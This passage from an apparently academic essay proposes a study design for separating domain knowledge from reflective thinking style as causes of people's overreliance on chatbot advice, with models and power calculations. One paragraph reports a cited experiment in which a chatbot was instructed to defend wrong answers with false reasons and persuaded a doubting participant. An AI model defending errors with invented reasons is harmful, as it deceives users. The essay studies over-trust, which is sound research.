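| Planning a trip | Pasting five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasting one to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
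| Summarising an article | Scrolling quickly, then pasting a long passage | Reading the article first, then making small edits |
| Ranking items | Going back to the chatbot for each item, or pausing and then questioning it | Reading the chatbot's answer, then ranking several items alone |

Some of these associations are partly a result of how overreliance was scored. For the trip and the article, the score was the share of planted errors that ended up in the participant's work. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs from the chatbot will include more errors than someone who writes a few lines, even if neither checks anything. Each stretch of the log is also assigned the person's score for the entire task, so a careful minute counts as a sign of overreliance if the person later pastes everything.

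Liu and colleagues interpret the patterns mostly through dual-process theory, treating rapid pasting as intuitive and careful editing as reflective. But differences in knowledge could produce the same patterns. Someone who has been to Copenhagen may stop to correct a wrong admission price, while someone who hasn't may paste it because it looks fine. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that novices may accept errors because they have no basis for judging them. They asked participants how familiar they were with chatbots and with the tasks, but didn't test what they knew about Copenhagen. Participants also had only 15 minutes for each task, so time pressure could have led to hasty pasting.

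Nine people who were ranking the survival items behaved in the way most likely to mislead an observer. They stopped for a while, then typed and revised questions to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" In a survey like Lee and colleagues', they could truthfully have reported thinking critically, yet their overreliance was high. At least some of them had noticed a problem and knew a relevant fact, but they took their doubts back to the same chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to defend its answer with false reasons. One participant described disagreeing with the chatbot, discussing it, and being convinced. A chatbot without such instructions might have admitted the mistake, and then the same questions would have been a good check.

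## A study that would tell the two explanations apart

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to test Ana, the accountant, and Ben, who knows some physics, on both subjects, and see whether Ben catches a chatbot's mistakes about tax law as well as its mistakes about ponds.

### Experts in one half, novices in the other

Suppose researchers recruit 150 physicists and 150 tax accountants and give them all the same questions, half on physics and half on tax law. Each person is an expert in one half and a novice in the other, while their age, intelligence and need for cognition stay the same. If the physicists follow more wrong AI advice about tax than about physics, being careful people can't by itself explain the difference.

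The researchers need both groups because one set of questions may be harder than the other. These invented figures show how much of the wrong advice each group follows.

| | Physics questions | Tax questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 30% | 60% |
| Accountants | 50% | 40% |

The physicists follow wrong advice 30 points more often outside their own field than in it, and the accountants 10 points more often. The average, 20 points, is the effect of leaving one's own field. Apart from that effect, both groups are 10 points more likely to follow the wrong advice about tax than about physics, which widens the physicists' gap and narrows the accountants'.

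Few studies allow a comparison like this. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Jones and colleagues come closest, because the same person could count as more expert in physics than in logic or probability. But those subjects overlap, and hardly any participants were advanced in any of them. Recchia and colleagues used fields that are much further apart, such as surgery and Lojban, but each person answered only one question in each.

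### What to measure, and when

Participants should take a knowledge test in both fields about a week before they see any advice. The test should cover the same topics as the main questions but not the same rules, because otherwise the knowledge account would be almost true by definition.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test being designed for employers to measure how well people work with AI. The test supplies every fact that a task requires, to try to keep knowledge of the job out of the score. A study of over-trust has to leave those facts out, because it examines what happens when people don't know them.

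The researchers should measure thinking style in the same early session, using the full 18-item Need for Cognition Scale and reflection problems that need no arithmetic, since physicists have had too much practice at arithmetic. One such problem is "You overtake the runner in second place. What place are you in now?" The tempting answer is first, but the right answer is second. A short test of fluid intelligence would help separate thinking style from ability.

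In the main sessions, people answer each question alone, state their confidence, see the chatbot's answer with a short explanation, and answer again. For each person and question, a computer randomly decides whether the advice is right or wrong, so every question has right advice for some people and wrong advice for others. The researchers should write both versions beforehand because, as Peh and colleagues point out, a live AI may respond differently to the same input, which adds chance differences between people's scores.

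Asking for a first answer also lets researchers work out the best result anyone could get by combining the person's judgement with the AI's, and compare it with what people actually do. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends asking for one partly for this reason. But answering first may also make people more resistant to the AI's advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people chose medicines for imaginary aliens with help from an AI. When short of time, they copied more of its wrong or second-best suggestions if they saw them straight away than if they had answered first (p = 0.04). Researchers running the proposed study could therefore show the advice straight away on a random third of the questions and check that the results are similar.

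Each question should have four options rather than two. With two, anyone whose first answer is wrong already agrees with any wrong advice. If there are four, the person and the chatbot can choose different wrong answers, so we can see whether an accountant who doesn't know a particular tax rule still recognises a bad answer about it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test in this way, and counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance.

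Checking is harder to record than answers. The researchers could put the chatbot's explanation behind a button and log who opens it and for how long. A link to a textbook would reveal more, but it would also give novices the knowledge they are supposed to lack. After the final answer, the researchers could ask people whether they think the advice contained a mistake, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* does. This would separate people who notice a mistake but follow the advice anyway from people who never notice it.

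Peh and colleagues also switch the AI off after people hand in their work, then ask them questions about that work. A similar question about the chatbot's reasoning would help separate people who copied its answer from people who read its explanation and believed it.

### A model of who follows advice

The main analysis could use a mixed logistic model, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome while allowing for lasting differences between people and between questions:

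log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁W + β₂K + β₃S + β₄WK + β₅WS + β₆KS + β₇WKS + u + v

p is the probability that a person switches to the chatbot's answer when their first answer was different. W is 1 if the advice is wrong and 0 if it is right. K is the person's knowledge of the question's field and S is their thinking-style score, both measured in standard deviations from the average. u is the person's remaining tendency to follow advice, and v is how tempting the advice on that question is. β₀ sets how often an average person follows right advice.

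| Coefficient | What it measures |
|---|---|
| β₁ | How much more, or less, an average person follows wrong advice than right advice |
| β₂ | Whether people follow more right advice in a field they know |
| β₃ | Whether reflective people follow more right advice |
| β₄ | Whether knowledge makes people better at telling wrong advice from right (negative if so) |
| β₅ | Whether a reflective style does the same (negative if so) |
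| β₆ | Whether style affects the following of right advice more where people know the field |
| β₇ | Whether style improves people's judgement of advice more where they know the field (negative if so) |

For someone of average thinking style, the effect of knowledge on following wrong advice is β₂ + β₄. If β₂ is 0.3 and β₄ is −1.1, the effect is −0.8. A person one standard deviation above average in knowledge would then follow about 40 per cent of wrong advice where an average person follows 60 per cent, and would also follow more right advice. If β₂ were −0.8 and β₄ were zero, the more knowledgeable person would follow just as little wrong advice, but would also follow less right advice. In signal detection terms, knowledge would then change c but not d′.

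This is why the model needs both right and wrong advice. Wolczynski and colleagues used a similar model to test whether people who feel they are experts accept more advice when an AI sometimes abstains. All the advice in their study was appropriate, so their model could not include W.

The researchers should also split K into two parts: a person's average score across both fields, and how far their score in a given field is above or below that average. People with a high average may just be more intelligent, but the second part compares each person only with themselves.

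Studies commonly count only disagreements, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does. But a physicist will disagree with correct advice about physics only on questions that physicists get wrong. The researchers should therefore repeat the analysis on all the questions, using people's first answers as the unaided baseline.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, fitted a model with much of this structure. Their 240 participants each judged whether 16 used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right about 12 of them. The model allowed for differences between people and between cars, and included people's expertise in cars. With expertise included, the remaining differences between people were almost zero.

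The model predicted whether final answers were correct, not whether people followed the advice, so this result could hide large differences in how much people over-trust AI. If an AI is right 75 per cent of the time, someone who follows 90 per cent of its right advice and 70 per cent of its wrong advice will be correct 75 per cent of the time (0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30). So will someone who follows 80 per cent of its right advice and 40 per cent of its wrong advice (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60), even though the first person overrelies far more.

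### Four patterns that could emerge

The table shows invented rates of following wrong advice under four possible explanations.

| | Less reflective, other field | More reflective, other field | Less reflective, own field | More reflective, own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only knowledge matters | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Only style matters | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Both matter and their effects add up | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
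| Style helps only where there is knowledge | 70% | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Every row starts at 70 per cent and ends at 30, so a study that compared unreflective novices with reflective experts would find the same 40-point difference whichever explanation was true. Studies that compare the public with doctors have roughly this problem when the doctors are also the more reflective group.

The last two rows differ only in how well reflective people perform outside their own field. Experiments that test experts only on their own subject therefore can't distinguish these two patterns, however many experts take part.

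Real results will be less tidy, and whether two effects "add up" depends partly on the scale. In the earlier example of people who check answers and spot errors, a careful style raised the share of mistakes caught from 18 to 72 per cent among people who knew the subject and from 2 to 8 per cent among those who didn't. In percentage points, the first effect is nine times as large as the second. In odds, which the model uses, a careful style multiplies the odds of catching a mistake by about 12 in the first group and about 4 in the second. Style still helps people who know the subject more, but the difference is much smaller. The researchers should report both scales and decide beforehand which one to use for their main test.

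### What it means for one predictor to be stronger

Suppose that people follow wrong advice 0.5 percentage points less often for each extra point on a 100-point knowledge test, and 10 percentage points less often for each extra point on a five-point need-for-cognition scale. We can't compare these numbers directly because the scales are different. Researchers usually multiply each effect by the standard deviation of its predictor, but the result then depends on who is in the study.

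In the two-field study, people might score about 90 in their own field and 30 in the other, which gives a standard deviation of about 30. If the standard deviation of need for cognition is 0.6, a difference of one standard deviation has an effect of 15 points for knowledge (0.5 × 30) and 6 for style (10 × 0.6). Among physics students whose test scores have a standard deviation of only 8, the effect of knowledge shrinks to 4 points and style looks stronger, even though each point of knowledge or style has the same effect as before.

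Recruiting specialists from two fields makes knowledge vary as much as possible, which would bias a comparison with thinking style in its favor. To make the comparison fairer, researchers could choose a population of interest, such as adults who ask chatbots about money, and give a representative sample of them the same tests. They could then multiply the effect of each extra point, estimated in the two-field study, by the standard deviation of scores in the survey. If knowledge had a standard deviation of 15 in that population, its effect would be 7.5 points against 6 for style, which is close to a tie. The researchers should also correct both effects for attenuation caused by measurement error, or the better-measured predictor will have an advantage.

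Another approach is to measure how much each predictor adds to the other. Suppose knowledge alone explains 12 per cent of the variation in following wrong advice, style alone explains 5 per cent, and the two together explain 14 per cent. Then knowledge adds 9 percentage points to style, style adds 2 to knowledge, and the remaining 3 could be credited to either. If style helps only people who have the knowledge, the variation explained by their interaction belongs to both, and no calculation can divide it fairly.

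Prediction is a harder test because a model can fit existing data well by chance. The researchers could fit the model to four-fifths of the participants and predict what the rest will do, once using only knowledge and once using only style. They could then predict who follows wrong advice in a third field, such as music theory. A general thinking style should predict this without any new measurement, but under the knowledge account, they would first have to test participants on music theory. Whichever comparison they use, they need a confidence interval for the difference between the two predictors.

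### How many wrong answers each person needs to see

One or two mistakes by a chatbot say little about how a particular person responds to its mistakes. Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, worked out how the reliability of a score, R, grows with the number of trials, L:

R = L / (L + C), where C = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

Here m is the average rate at which people follow wrong advice, and s is the standard deviation of people's true rates. If m is 50 per cent and s is 20 percentage points, C is 0.25/0.04 − 1, or 5.25. Four wrong suggestions per person, the number in the used-car experiment, would then give a reliability of only 0.43. Reaching 0.8, a common benchmark, would take 21 wrong suggestions per person. If s is 10 points, C is 24 and the number rises to 96.

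These are numbers of usable cases. If people's first answers differ from wrong advice about 70 per cent of the time, they need to see 30 wrong suggestions to produce 21 disagreements. If the chatbot is wrong 30 per cent of the time, that takes 100 questions, 50 in each field. Kadlec and colleagues found that some abilities vary from day to day, so it would be better to spread the questions over at least two days.

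Recruiting more people doesn't make up for giving each of them too few trials. *Replicate Me if You Can*, a paper on measuring individual differences in reading, cites the argument that having too few participants adds random noise, while having too few trials can systematically bias the results.

A sample of 150 people from each profession is a reasonable start. Suppose the true correlation between thinking style and following wrong advice is −0.20, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.8. The observed correlation will be about −0.16, and the study will need about 290 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. An effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people, and the effect of thinking style could easily differ by that little between a person's own field and the other one. Detecting that difference might take nearly 1,200 specialists, which would probably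 require several laboratories to work together.

Experiments typically use a chatbot that is wrong 30 per cent of the time. In *Adjust for Trust*, people solved 30 problems with an AI that was 71 or 64 per cent accurate, so they saw about 9 or 11 mistakes. If a chatbot were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, people would have to answer 600 questions to see 30 mistakes, and they might be right to check its answers less. A second sample, with many people, could receive advice at this lower error rate. Each person would see too few mistakes to be scored individually, but the sample would be large enough to check whether the average effects of knowledge and style still hold.

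When people answer questions in two fields, a physicist who sees the chatbot make repeated errors about physics may also stop believing it about tax, and would then appear less prone to over-trust in a field they know nothing about. Jones and colleagues found no such carry-over when people received no feedback, but their participants were not specialists. The researchers should give no feedback, randomise which field comes first, and present the advice in each field as coming from a different chatbot.

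### Teaching half the novices

Researchers can't randomly assign people to become physicists, but everyone in this study is a novice in one field, and knowledge of that field can be randomized. A second arm could recruit new participants from the same professions and randomly give half of them a short course in the field they don't know. The rest would take an equally long course on something irrelevant, such as the history of architecture. Both groups would then take the knowledge test and answer the questions with the chatbot.

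The course should teach principles, not the answers to the questions. It should not mention AI, because a warning about chatbots could make people suspicious without teaching them any tax law. Earlier experiments that gave people domain knowledge showed it on the screen while they worked, which may also have prompted them to think. People who took a course a day earlier would have to recall the knowledge themselves.

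A few hours of teaching will give a physicist much less accounting knowledge than an accountant has, so the researchers should judge the course's effect against how much it taught. If the course raises test scores by 20 points, and each point is expected to reduce how often people follow wrong advice by 0.5 percentage points, the taught group should follow it about 10 percentage points less often. If they follow it as often as before, the specialists' advantage may come from something else that people have only in their own field, such as confidence or professional pride.

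A third group could take a course in careful reasoning instead. Liu reanalysed an experiment that used such a tutorial and found that people became better at judging their own performance, but did no better when the AI was wrong. The two-field study could show whether such a course helps people in the field they already know.

### Results that would refute each account

The researchers should decide in advance how small an effect has to be to count as zero, because a non-significant result doesn't refute anything by itself. If they choose 5 percentage points, the whole confidence interval has to lie between −5 and 5.

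The knowledge account would be wrong if people were no better at telling right advice from wrong in their own field than in the other field, and if the course raised test scores without improving their judgement of advice. The account would also fail to explain good judgement if people followed less wrong advice in their own field but rejected right advice as often as wrong advice, because specialists would then only be more confident.

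The style account would be wrong if reflective people judged advice no better than others in either field. The questionnaires might miss the part of thinking style that matters, but the study can also test for traits that nobody measured. In the alien experiment, people who copied a lot of bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, although the links with need for cognition were only marginal. Both halves used the same task, so skill at the task could explain this consistency. In the two-field study, the researchers can take each person's tendency to follow wrong advice in physics, adjust it for knowledge, and compare it with the same person's tendency in tax law. If the two are unrelated, no general trait, measured or not, can explain much of the difference between people.

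If reflective people do better only in their own field, the broad version of the style account is wrong, because Ben would not have caught the mistake about tax. But style could still explain why he catches a mistake about the pond that another physicist with the same knowledge misses.
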